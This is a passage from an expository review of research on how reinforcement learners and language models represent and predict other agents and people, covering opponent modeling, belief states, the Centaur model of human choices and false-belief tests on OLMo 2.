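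Other researchers have built that assumption in deliberately. As Mon-Williams and colleagues describe it, Raileanu and colleagues (2018) avoided a separate model of other agents by having the learner use its own policy to infer their goals. Write π(a | s, g) for the probability that the learner itself would take action a in situation s if it had goal g. The learner watches another agent and picks the goal that makes the observed actions most probable:

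g* = argmax_g Π_t π(a_t | s_t, g).

Suppose the learner would step east with probability 0.9 if its goal were a blue ball and 0.3 if its goal were a red one. After it sees the other agent take two steps east, the blue ball is (0.9/0.3)² = 9 times as likely as the red one to be that agent's goal. This is inverse planning with the learner's own action probabilities in place of a handwritten planner, and it is a close machine counterpart to simulation theory. It also supplies the outside assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires.

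Raileanu and colleagues' method should work as long as other agents act much as the learner would. But a cautious learner that watches a reckless agent take a short, dangerous path will look for a goal that would make a cautious agent take it. In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) object that the method also assumes every agent is pursuing one goal from a fixed list, when in many settings no such list exists.

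### How much a dedicated opponent model adds

Seeing an agent adapt to its partner is not enough to tell how much of its success comes from knowing the partner. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, measured this by adding an explicit opponent model that they could switch off. In their game, two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees only nearby squares. A transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, uses the learner's recent observations to predict where the opponent is heading. After each game, a program labels the record with the places the opponent actually reached, and the transformer trains on these labels. Its prediction becomes an extra input to the network that chooses the learner's moves.

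The table gives results from a map with seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, where an even split would give each agent 3.5. The figures show how many more pieces the learner with an opponent model collected than a learner without one. For the last column, the researchers replaced the predictions with zeros after training.

| Opponent | How far agents see | Advantage with predictions | Advantage with predictions blanked |
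|---|---|---|---|
| Takes nearest food (used in training) | 2 squares | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Takes nearest food (used in training) | 5 squares | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Picks food at random | 2 squares | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Picks food at random | 5 squares | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Follows the learner to deny it food | 2 squares | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Follows the learner to deny it food | 5 squares | +0.02 | −0.10 |

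The opponent model helped most against opponents that were looking for food. It helped little against an opponent that followed the learner and whose plans therefore depended on what the learner did. On a second map with plenty of food close together, both learners did about equally well whenever training succeeded, since losing one piece of food to an opponent matters little if another is nearby.

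Petran and Edelkamp also tried a less stable training method, which updates the value of a move using only the next step's reward. Learners without an opponent model often trained badly with this method, while those with one never collapsed. On the map with scattered food, learners with an opponent model kept much of their advantage after the researchers blanked its predictions, so the model had also helped the rest of the network to train.

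These results come from three training runs per condition, and the differences against the pursuing opponent are well within the variation between runs. Blanking an input also gives a network a kind of input that was absent from training, which could impair it for reasons unrelated to the opponent. The opponent model receives up to 50 past observations that the simpler learner does not, so some of its benefit may come from memory rather than from modeling the opponent. Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that they did not separate these two effects.

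When they trained the opponent model and the rest of the learner together from random weights, the early predictions were useless, and the learner came to ignore them and rarely recovered, so they had to train the opponent model on recorded games first. This contrasts with the experience of Mon-Williams and colleagues. A network may not learn to use a partner or opponent model that doesn't help early in training, even if the model would be worth having.

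Different games also call for different predictions about an opponent. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compare rock-paper-scissors, where only the next move matters, with chess, where a player must also consider positions many moves ahead. Their system trains separate encoders to predict the opponent's actions, what the opponent sees, future states of the game and the learner's own future rewards, then learns how much weight to give each encoder. They report that it matched or outperformed the best existing methods across several games. In some of them, predicting the learner's own rewards produced a more useful representation than predicting the opponent's actions or future states. This favours a narrow agent model that keeps only what affects the learner's success.

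### Player skill in chess transcripts

A network that only predicts text takes no actions, but it may still predict better if it represents whose behaviour it is predicting. For example, a strong chess player and a beginner will often move differently in the same position. Adam Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a language model to predict the next character in transcripts of real games. The model received no instruction to estimate skill, but linear probes could recover both the state of the board and the players' skill from its activations.

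Karvonen also derived a pattern of activation associated with high skill and added it to the model's activations as it played. This increased its win rate by up to 2.6 times, so the information was connected to the model's choice of moves. It is less clear that the pattern represents a belief about a player, because adding it may instead strengthen something that goes with skill, such as close attention to the state of the board.

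### Separate beliefs about separate agents

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) designed the agents that their network would observe, so they could know exactly what an ideal observer would believe about them. Nobody knows this for the players in a recorded chess game. Each agent is a small machine with two or three hidden states. At every step it receives a symbol, emits a symbol and moves to a hidden state, according to fixed probabilities. Two agents send symbols to each other, and a transformer is trained to predict the sequence. In the main experiment, the transformer received each pair of symbols as one of six tokens, so the input did not show which part came from which agent.

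An ideal observer of these agents would maintain a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state given the symbols seen so far. A belief state is the observer's belief about the agents' hidden states, unlike the belief in the Sally-Anne story, which is Sally's own belief about the marble.

The observer could track both agents together or each one separately. Suppose each agent has three hidden states and the second can send three symbols. The observer also needs a belief about the symbol the second agent has just sent, because that symbol influences the first agent's next action but has not yet appeared in the observed sequence. The two hidden states and the symbol have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations. Their probabilities must add up to 1, so tracking the agents together takes 26 numbers. Tracking them separately takes 2 numbers for the first agent's hidden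 state and 8 for the nine combinations of the second agent's hidden state and symbol, for a total of 10.

Ehrlich and colleagues proved that the shorter description loses no information, as long as the observer's initial beliefs about the two agents are independent. The agents influence each other only through the symbols they exchange, and the observer sees all of these. Once it knows the symbols, learning more about one agent's hidden state would not help it infer the other's.

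The saving grows quickly with the number of agents. In another experiment, two to five agents sat in a ring and each passed its output to the next. With nine combinations per agent, a joint belief about five agents takes 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs take 40. Ehrlich and colleagues measured how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's final-layer activations. For three or more agents, the count was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. Halving or doubling the transformer's width barely changed the count in the three-agent version, so the size of the representation depended mainly on the process that generated the data.

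### Testing whether the transformer uses its beliefs

In the main experiment with two agents, linear probes recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about each agent almost perfectly by the end of training. R², which is 1 when a probe accounts for all the variation in a quantity, was at least 0.992 for both. In a version with the agents' roles swapped, however, R² was already at least 0.83 before training. The sequences were only eight tokens long, and a network with random weights apparently preserves enough information about them for a probe to work out most of the belief. Training raised R² to at least 0.998, which reduced the unexplained variation from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%.

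Ehrlich and colleagues also patched the activations. In the transformer's final layer, they replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence and left the belief about the other agent unchanged. They then calculated what an ideal observer with that combination of beliefs would predict. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's original prediction and this target. When they moved the belief only part of the way, the prediction also moved part of the way, which is further evidence that the transformer's output depends continuously on the belief.

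This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone can provide, because a probe can find directions that mirror a belief but have little effect on the output. Some of the directions in this experiment were like that, and editing the activations along the probes' directions did not reliably change the transformer's predictions. The edits worked when the researchers instead fitted a model of how the beliefs produce the activations and used it to decide what to change.

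The two beliefs partly overlapped in the activations. The researchers removed the part of each edit that overlapped with the other agent's belief, which was between 23% and 66% of the edit. In most of the processes they tested, the remainder still closed at least 89.5% of the gap.

Two processes behaved differently, and both included a simple nonunifilar source, a type of agent whose hidden state an observer cannot always work out from its output. In one process, edits closed 74% and 90% of the gap for the two agents. In the other, they closed 69% for one agent and −41% for its partner, meaning the edit moved the partner's prediction further from the target. Removing the overlap raised the worst result only to 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why these cases failed.

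### Agents as a way of describing data

It would be natural to conclude that the transformer discovered that two agents had produced its data. However, Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any pair of sequences can be described as the output of two interacting agents. The proof uses the ordinary rule for splitting a joint probability:

P(x_t, y_t | past) = P(y_t | past) · P(x_t | y_t, past).

The first factor describes an agent that chooses y in response to everything it has received so far. The second describes an agent that sees y and chooses x. One could describe any pair of sequences this way, even if they come from nothing that resembles an agent, such as hourly readings of temperature and air pressure.

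Describing a process as several agents is useful only if those agents are simple. In the experiments, the data came from agents with very few hidden states, so separate beliefs about each agent were a much shorter summary than a joint belief about all of them. A transformer that learns short summaries will then represent the agents separately, without any prior expectation that agents exist. If a process has several equally short descriptions, nobody yet knows which one a transformer would learn. The experiments also used small transformers trained only on artificial sequences, and the agents had no goals or beliefs about the world for the transformer to represent.

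### When part of the exchange is hidden

The advantage of separate beliefs depends on the observer seeing everything the agents exchange. Suppose Anne is equally likely to be calm or angry. She sends a different message in each mood, and the message puts Sally in the same mood. An observer who reads the message knows both moods, while one who doesn't knows only that they match. With separate beliefs, the second observer would assign each woman a 50% chance of being calm, and therefore a 25% chance that Anne is calm and Sally is angry, which is impossible. The observer needs a joint belief to keep track of the match.

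Ehrlich and colleagues call this loss of detail *coarse-graining*. They tested it with a pair of agents that had five hidden states each. For an observer who saw both agents' symbols, 8 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the ideal belief state. When they hid either agent's symbols, the number rose to about 22. They also trained transformers on five versions of the process. Transformers given both agents' symbols needed an average of 16 dimensions to capture 95% of the variation in their activations, while those given only one agent's symbols needed an average of 27 or 28. In all ten comparisons, the transformer with less information needed more dimensions, with differences ranging from 2 to 21. The effect disappeared when the researchers counted the dimensions needed to capture only 80% of the variation, so it lies in the finer details of the representation.

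The same difficulty should arise in data about people, because records of what people do usually omit much of what each person saw and said to the others. A network trained on such records may therefore do better by representing people jointly, even if each person's behaviour would be simple to describe separately.

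## Predictions compared with recorded human decisions

Records from psychology experiments are more complete than most data about people because they include what each participant saw and did. Unlike Ehrlich and colleagues, who could look up the hidden states of their artificial agents, researchers using these records cannot look up what a participant wanted or believed. But they can check an observer's predictions against the recorded choices, and compare observers that started from different assumptions about people.

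Many of these experiments study *risky choice*, in which a person picks one of two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. For example, most people would rather have $0 for certain than an even chance of winning or losing $100, although both options pay $0 on average. A gamble's average payoff is its *expected value*. A simple standard of rationality is to always pick the gamble with the higher expected value, but people often depart from it.

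### Scoring predictions of people

Researchers train an observer on part of the data and score it on the rest. Holding out participants measures how well the observer predicts new people in familiar tasks, while holding out gambles or whole experiments measures how well its predictions generalize to new situations.

For groups, the usual score is the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose an option. If 70% chose gamble A and the observer predicted 60%, the error is 0.1², or 0.01. For single choices, it is the negative-logarithm loss that Rabinowitz and colleagues used for ToMnet's action predictions. Lower is better, and a 50/50 guess between two options scores 0.69.

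People's inconsistency limits both scores. If someone picks A on a random 70% of occasions, an observer who knows this exactly will still average −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61, which is not much better than guessing. The observer can do better only if the choices follow some further pattern, which may have little to do with the gambles. If a person repeats her previous choice 90% of the time, an observer who sees her earlier choices can score 0.33 without knowing what she is choosing between.

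### A prior made from psychological theory

In 2015, researchers held a competition to predict people's choices between gambles in 90 problems. Ho and Griffiths report that models written by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning methods, which had too few examples to learn from. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) gave a neural network the psychologists' knowledge before training it on any human data.

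They started from BEAST, a psychological model in which a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0.

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, and e is random noise. ST stands for four tendencies that lead people to depart from expected value: assuming the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending mainly to whether they will gain or lose, and trying to avoid immediate regret.

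Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new gamble problems, used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained it further on the small set of real choices, changing the weights only slightly at each step to preserve what it had learned from BEAST. On the 2015 problems, a similar network trained only on the human data had a squared error of 0.0739, or a typical miss of 27 percentage points. BEAST had an error of 0.0099, and the best earlier combination of theory and machine learning had an error of 0.0070. The network trained first on BEAST's predictions had an error of 0.0053, or a typical miss of about 7 points. On a larger competition set from 2018, the same method had an error 16% lower than the winner's.

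These test sets were small enough for chance to affect the results, so Bourgin and colleagues collected a much larger dataset, choices13k. It contains 242,879 judgments on 13,006 gamble problems, with an average of 16 participants per problem. They trained networks on increasing amounts of this data, with and without the prior from BEAST, and tested them on a held-out fifth of the problems.

| Human gamble problems used in training (approximate) | Reduction in squared error due to the prior |
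|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 |
| 2,600 | 0.0009 |
| 5,200 | 0.0003 |
| 7,800 | 0.0002 |
| 10,400 | 0.00002 |

With about 100 training problems, the prior cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016. With the full training set, the networks with and without the prior both had an error of about 0.0095, although the one with the prior reached it in fewer passes through the data. At that size, the architecture mattered more than the prior. Replacing an ordinary network with a sparse one that had about a tenth as many connections reduced the error from 0.0103 to 0.0091.

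Part of the remaining error comes from the small number of participants per problem. If 70% of all people would choose a gamble, the share in a sample of 16 will differ from 70% by chance. Each participant answered each problem five times. The expected squared difference is 0.0026 if a person's five answers are independent and 0.013 if they are always the same. The networks' errors lie within this range, so they may have had little left to learn about these gambles.

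The experiment shows that a prior from theory can replace a large amount of human data. However, psychologists had designed BEAST to explain the results of earlier experiments on people, so the network still received human data indirectly, in condensed form. The tests also cannot show how well the network predicts people's choices on unfamiliar kinds of gamble, because Bourgin and colleagues drew the problems in the human data from the same set they had used to train the network on BEAST.

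### Adding and removing theoretical constraints

Peterson and colleagues used the large dataset to test which theoretical assumptions help. In addition to the networks that learned a utility function u, they trained a version based on prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, in which a gamble's value is

Σᵢ π(pᵢ) u(xᵢ).

The function π changes how much each probability counts. If π(0.01) is 0.05, for example, a 1% chance of a prize is weighted as if it were 5%, which would make a lottery ticket look attractive. The network learned both π and u from the choices.

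Other networks had fewer constraints. One could assign any value to a gamble, but that value could not depend on the alternative. Under the exponential formula for choice, this limits the percentages the network can predict. For example, if 70% of people pick A over B and 70% pick B over C, the odds multiply to (7/3)², so the model must predict that 84% will pick A over C. The least constrained network took both gambles as input together and could predict any percentage, so it could represent regret, which depends on what the other gamble would have paid.

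According to Ho and Griffiths, this unconstrained network predicted people's choices better than every existing psychological theory when it was trained on the whole dataset. A model that mixed several classic theories did equally well with much less data. So people's choices contain regularities that no single theory captured, though the theories together came close. When data are scarce, the right constraints supply regularities that the network would otherwise have to learn.

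A useful prior can come from training on arithmetic rather than from a theory of people. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) trained a language model on synthetic arithmetic problems, including expected-value calculations, then tested how well its internal activations could account for human choices. They did so best when the probabilities and amounts in the problems occurred about as often as they do in the real world. Training on realistic numbers apparently supplied some of the structure that BEAST's equations had supplied in the earlier work.

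### One network for 160 experiments

The networks above predict only choices between gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, set out to predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in gambling, memory, learning from rewards and other tasks.

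Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had pretrained on text. They continued its training on Psych-101 to produce a model called Centaur. During this training, the model predicted each choice that a participant had made, and only these predictions affected the training.

They left Llama's own weights unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix of weights W, the corrected output is

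Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where α sets the strength of the correction and training changes only L₁ and L₂. These two matrices are long and thin, with a shared dimension of 8. For a W with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, they contain 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Across the whole model, the additions came to 0.15% of Llama's size. That is still around 100 million numbers, compared with fewer than 10,000 in Bourgin and colleagues' best network.

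The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with 14 cognitive and statistical models built for particular kinds of task. They also tested it on experiments not in Psych-101. The table gives the average negative logarithm of the probability each model assigned to people's responses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Model designed for the task |
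|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its average of 0.44 corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Even without special training on these records, Llama was almost as good as models built on decades of psychological research. A smaller version of Centaur, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did about as well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on new ones. Pretraining therefore seems to matter most on unfamiliar tasks.

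Some of Centaur's lead comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. They fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's predictions could use a participant's whole history in the experiment and adjust to that person. Some of the specialised models also learn from earlier rewards, but they cannot adjust for a participant who learns unusually slowly or chooses unusually carelessly. The test therefore measures both general expectations about people and adaptation to an individual, and Centaur had an advantage in the second.

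The results on new experiments also need careful interpretation. For the three-option task, the specialised model used parameters fitted to a two-option task, and its score of 0.98 was only slightly better than the 1.10 from guessing evenly. The logical reasoning items came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers per question. If the experiment kept that format, guessing evenly would have scored 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

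### Does Centaur follow the task?

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* separates task information from a participant's earlier choices. Centaur still outperformed specialised models when the input contained no task description. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the choice history. The paper concludes that much of Centaur's advantage comes from regularities in sequences of choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

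Another group changed the prompts for the four tasks in which Centaur had predicted people best. They removed the instructions, removed the task context, or told Centaur to answer "J" every time. Centaur still generally predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models did. An observer that followed the instruction would have expected people to answer "J". But if the transcript showed someone repeatedly ignoring that instruction, a sensible observer would stop expecting them to follow it.

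People really do have these habits, so Centaur can legitimately use them to predict choices. Bourgin and colleagues treated one such habit as a nuisance and excluded participants who picked gambles on the same side of the screen more than 80% of the time. A habit of repeating choices reveals little about what a person wants or believes, but it would easily carry over to an experiment with a new story or a third option. Good scores on new experiments therefore don't rule out that Centaur relies on such habits.

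Musslick (2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next response from producing a whole sequence of responses without any human choices to follow. In an experiment with two options, one may pay more often until, at some point, the other becomes the better choice. A model that mostly predicts that people will repeat their last choice may predict each choice quite well. If it had to play alone, it would repeat its own choices whatever they paid, and would not respond to the switch.

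Binz and colleagues ran tests of this kind in three experiments, feeding Centaur's own choices back into it. In a task with two options of unknown value, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. It also explored uncertain options about as much as people did. In another task, as with people, some of its simulated participants repeated whatever had just been rewarded, others planned using the structure of the task, and others mixed the two. A model that only repeated choices could not have produced this variety. But both tasks were in Centaur's training data, so the tests show less about what it would do in a new one.

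The third simulation tested predictions about other agents. In the original study, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent in economic games, and did better with people. Centaur, in the role of a participant, correctly predicted the human moves 64% of the time and the artificial ones 35%. Binz and colleagues took this as evidence that Centaur's knowledge is specific to humans. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues, however, that a model of this type could learn almost any behavioural data with enough statistical regularity, including data from nonhuman sources. Both claims can be true, because Centaur could have learned something specific to humans from human data even if the same method would learn other behaviour from other data.

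*Not Even Wrong* objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, because it specifies no mechanism. *Centaur: A model without a theory* likewise values the dataset but disputes the model's contribution to theory. Critics quoted by Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits and respond faster than a person can. A model that had learned how human memory works should have similar limits on recall.

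Binz and colleagues agree that Centaur is not yet a theory, but they used it to improve one. In one task, people chose between two products, each with four expert ratings. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted their choices less accurately than Centaur did. They looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted but the rule had not, and found that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

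### What language models expect people to choose

Ordinary language models also make predictions about people without training on Psych-101. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models from 2024 to predict people's choices in 9,831 of the choices13k problems. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. Liu and colleagues correlated the predictions with people's actual choices and with the choice of the gamble with the higher expected value, where a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking.

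| Model | With people's choices: direct | With people's choices: after reasoning | With higher expected value: direct | With higher expected value: after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 0.58 | Not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

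People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. After reasoning, every model predicted that people would follow expected value more closely than they did, and the strongest models predicted people would follow it almost always. Liu and colleagues got similar results when they asked for the percentage of people who would choose each gamble. When they asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

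The published figures are slightly inconsistent. GPT-4o's predictions after reasoning differed from the expected-value rule on only about 3% of problems, so the two should have had nearly the same squared error against people's choices. The published errors are 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for the rule. Perhaps the researchers calculated the human figures on a slightly different set of problems. If so, people's choices may be somewhat closer to the rule than the published 0.48, but still much further from it than GPT-4o's predictions, at 0.94.

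It is also unclear how stable these expectations are. When GPT-4-Turbo answered directly, its predictions looked like a mixture of two patterns, one that used the stated probabilities properly and one that ignored them. Reasoning may have led the models to calculate expected value because it is easy to calculate, without any settled expectation that people do the same.

### Inferring what people want

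Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They used an experiment by Alan Jern and colleagues in which participants ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Someone who takes one candy instead of a bag with two others probably likes that candy a lot. Accepting one electric shock instead of two others is much weaker evidence of liking that shock, because most people would prefer fewer shocks.

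Jern and colleagues had found that people's rankings for candies correlated at 0.98 with those of a Bayesian observer that assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. Liu and colleagues had the language models compare the choices in pairs and built rankings from the answers. After reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for candies correlated at 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with the Bayesian observer's. For shocks, the correlations were 0.87 with people's ranking and 0.68 with the Bayesian observer's, so GPT-4o tended to differ from the Bayesian observer in the same places people did.

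Liu and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, expect others to act rationally. This is plausible, but the two halves of their study use different standards of rationality. The gambles test whether models predict that people will always choose the higher expected value. The Bayesian observer in the candy experiment assumes that people make mistakes, and an observer that assumed many more mistakes would probably rank the choices in a similar order. The models' agreement with people's rankings therefore shows that they infer preferences from choices much as people do, but it gives little information about how rational they expect people to be.

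Liu and colleagues did not make a direct comparison by asking people to predict others' choices between the same gambles, but they cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich that supports their view. People in that study correctly predicted whether others would seek or avoid risk, but underestimated how strongly they would do so, so the predictions were closer to expected value than the choices were. Language models may have learned the same tendency from human writing. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes from published text, and that people who rate a model's answers reward what they expect to see, but they tested neither explanation.

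### How language models choose for themselves

A language model's own choices don't necessarily match its predictions about people, because it could maximise expected value itself and still predict that people won't. The more recent evidence concerns only the models' own choices. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 360 people three psychological tasks. In one, players bet on the colour of the box that hid a coin. People bet little when the odds were 6 to 4 and much more when they were 9 to 1. Two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, bet about 90% whatever the odds.

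*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of another 360 people. Models trained for reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value rule. The leading conversational models had correlations below 0.5 with the rule, but their correlations with human choices were also low, at most 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of 0.14 with the rule, much lower than in Liu and colleagues' data, probably because the study used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out human departures from the rule.

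Ge and colleagues compared related open models and found that training in mathematical reasoning was the main difference between the two groups. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics followed expected value much more closely than the conversational version. The same training could also change a model's predictions about people, if the model makes them by working out what it would choose itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's answers after reasoning had a correlation of 0.94 with expected value when it predicted people's choices and 0.90 when it made the choice itself. One would expect similar correlations from a system that uses its own decision-making to predict others, as in simulation theory, but they would also occur if both questions prompted the same calculation.

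## Training records of open language models

Researchers can tell little from a finished language model about which part of its training produced its expectations about people. A few developers publish enough to investigate this. The Allen Institute for AI released its OLMo 2 models with their training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. EleutherAI, a research group, did the same for an older family of models called Pythia. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same false-belief test and find when the answers begin to depend on what a character has seen.

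### A test with 192 passages

Sean Trott and others wrote such a test for a 2023 study of GPT-3, and three studies from 2026 reused it. In one of its 12 stories, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores the wine in the garage and gets a drink from the fridge. Marta decides the wine should be cold and moves it to the fridge. David, who has been out for snacks, then wants to serve the wine. The passage stops just before naming a place, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "garage" and "fridge".

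Each story has 16 versions, which combine four choices:

- David is out when Marta moves the wine (false belief), or he watches her move it (true belief).
- The last sentence is "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the".
- The story mentions the garage first or the fridge first.
- The story mentions the garage last or the fridge last.

Many simple rules score exactly 50%, because the correct answer is the old location in the false-belief versions and the new location in the true-belief versions. A model that always names the old location gets every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong. A model that names whichever place the story mentioned last is right half the time in both versions. A model that names the old location after "thinks" and the new one after "goes" also scores 50%.

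A model could still score well on the test by following a simple rule based on wording, without representing what David believes. In the published examples, the true-belief versions say that David "watches" the move, and the false-belief versions say that it happens while he is gone.

### How much text can supply

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the passages to 41 open models from five families. They first tested whether the ratio between the two probabilities changed reliably with what David had seen, which is a weaker requirement than giving the right answer. For example, a model that assigns "garage" four times the probability of "fridge" when David was out, and twice the probability when he watched, is sensitive to his knowledge but picks the garage both times. After correction for the number of tests, only 14 of the 41 models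 were sensitive to belief even by this standard.

The models averaged 56.4% accuracy. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.5%, while the 613 human participants, who each read one passage, scored 82.7%. In a supplementary test of seven larger models, several with about 70 billion parameters, all seven were sensitive to belief, but none scored above 73.4%.

Trott and colleagues also tested whether patterns in text could account for people's answers. If they could, knowing whether a character saw the move would not improve predictions of people's answers based on a model's probabilities for the passage. It improved the predictions for every model. The best model's probabilities accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers across passages. What a character had seen also affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

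These results suggest that text can supply some sensitivity to belief, and they set a lower limit on how much, because a better learner might extract more from the same text. Trott and colleagues left out the strongest closed models because outsiders do not know how their developers trained them. The models they tested were trained on far more words than any person encounters in a lifetime, so the findings do not show that a child could learn as much from language alone. Post-training is unlikely to explain the best result, because the 13B model scored about as well without it.

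### What the word "thinks" suggests

Models were more likely to name the old location after "David thinks" than after "David goes", whether or not he had watched the move. Trott and colleagues found the same tendency in people. With the rest of the passage held equal, "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the old location by about 2.8 for people and about 2.9 for the median model. Unlike the effect of what David saw, this effect was as large in models as in people.

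Linguists have an explanation for the effect. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store normally says "Alex knows that Bo went to the store", so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone. If writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or mistaken beliefs, a model can learn the association from word patterns, without working out what Alex has seen. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies counted how often "thinks" introduces a false statement in the training data.

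The association can make a model look better at reasoning about beliefs than it is. If a test contains only false-belief stories and always asks where a character "thinks" the object is, a model can score well by relying on the association alone.

### OLMo 2 at four sizes

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models from six families and then followed OLMo 2 through its training. They chose OLMo 2 partly because they could check whether it had trained on the test. They searched the post-training data for the exact wording of the test passages and found no matches. The pretraining data were too large to search this way, so they ruled out sources such as code and mathematical proofs by type. For pages collected from the web, they looked up known links to the archive that holds the test. The crawler had visited some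 of these pages but had not saved the passages.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues say they are certain that the test was absent from the training data. Their evidence about the pretraining data does not support certainty, because the check could have missed a copy posted elsewhere. OLMo 2's training data may also have included many other stories like the one about Sally and Anne, which is among the best-known tests in psychology.

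The table gives the accuracy of each size of OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage of pretraining. Each figure for false or true belief is based on 48 passages.

| OLMo 2 model | Last sentence | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | "goes to get" | 0.250 | 0.771 | 0.51 |
| 1B | "thinks" | 0.292 | 0.750 | 0.52 |
| 7B | "goes to get" | 0.042 | 1.000 | 0.52 |
| 7B | "thinks" | 0.562 | 0.688 | 0.63 |
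| 13B | "goes to get" | 0.542 | 0.896 | 0.72 |
| 13B | "thinks" | 0.938 | 0.188 | 0.56 |
| 32B | "goes to get" | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.79 |
| 32B | "thinks" | 0.979 | 0.354 | 0.67 |

With "thinks", the 13B model gets 94% of the false-belief passages right but only 19% of the true-belief passages. It names the old location in 94% of passages when David was out and in 81% when he watched the wine being moved. Its average of 0.56 is close to the 0.50 it would get by always naming the old location.

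The same model does much better when the last sentence has an action verb. It then names the old location in 54% of the false-belief passages and 10% of the true-belief ones, a difference of 44 percentage points, compared with 13 points after "thinks". False-belief accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of how well the model understands David, because it is higher after "thinks" even though what David saw has less effect on the model's answers there.

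The 7B model shows the opposite bias with action verbs, naming the new location in 94 of 96 passages. The 32B model with action verbs gives the best evidence of sensitivity to belief. It answers correctly in at least three quarters of the passages in each condition, which none of the simple rules about location or word order could achieve.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones, but their table supports the claim about true beliefs only roughly. After "thinks", accuracy on true beliefs falls sharply between 7B and 13B but partly recovers at 32B. After an action verb, it falls steadily from 7B to 32B, but accuracy on false beliefs rises by more, so the average of the two improves. The two largest models answer with the old location more often than the two smallest, which lowers their scores on true beliefs and partly hides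 an overall improvement in distinguishing true-belief cases from false-belief ones.

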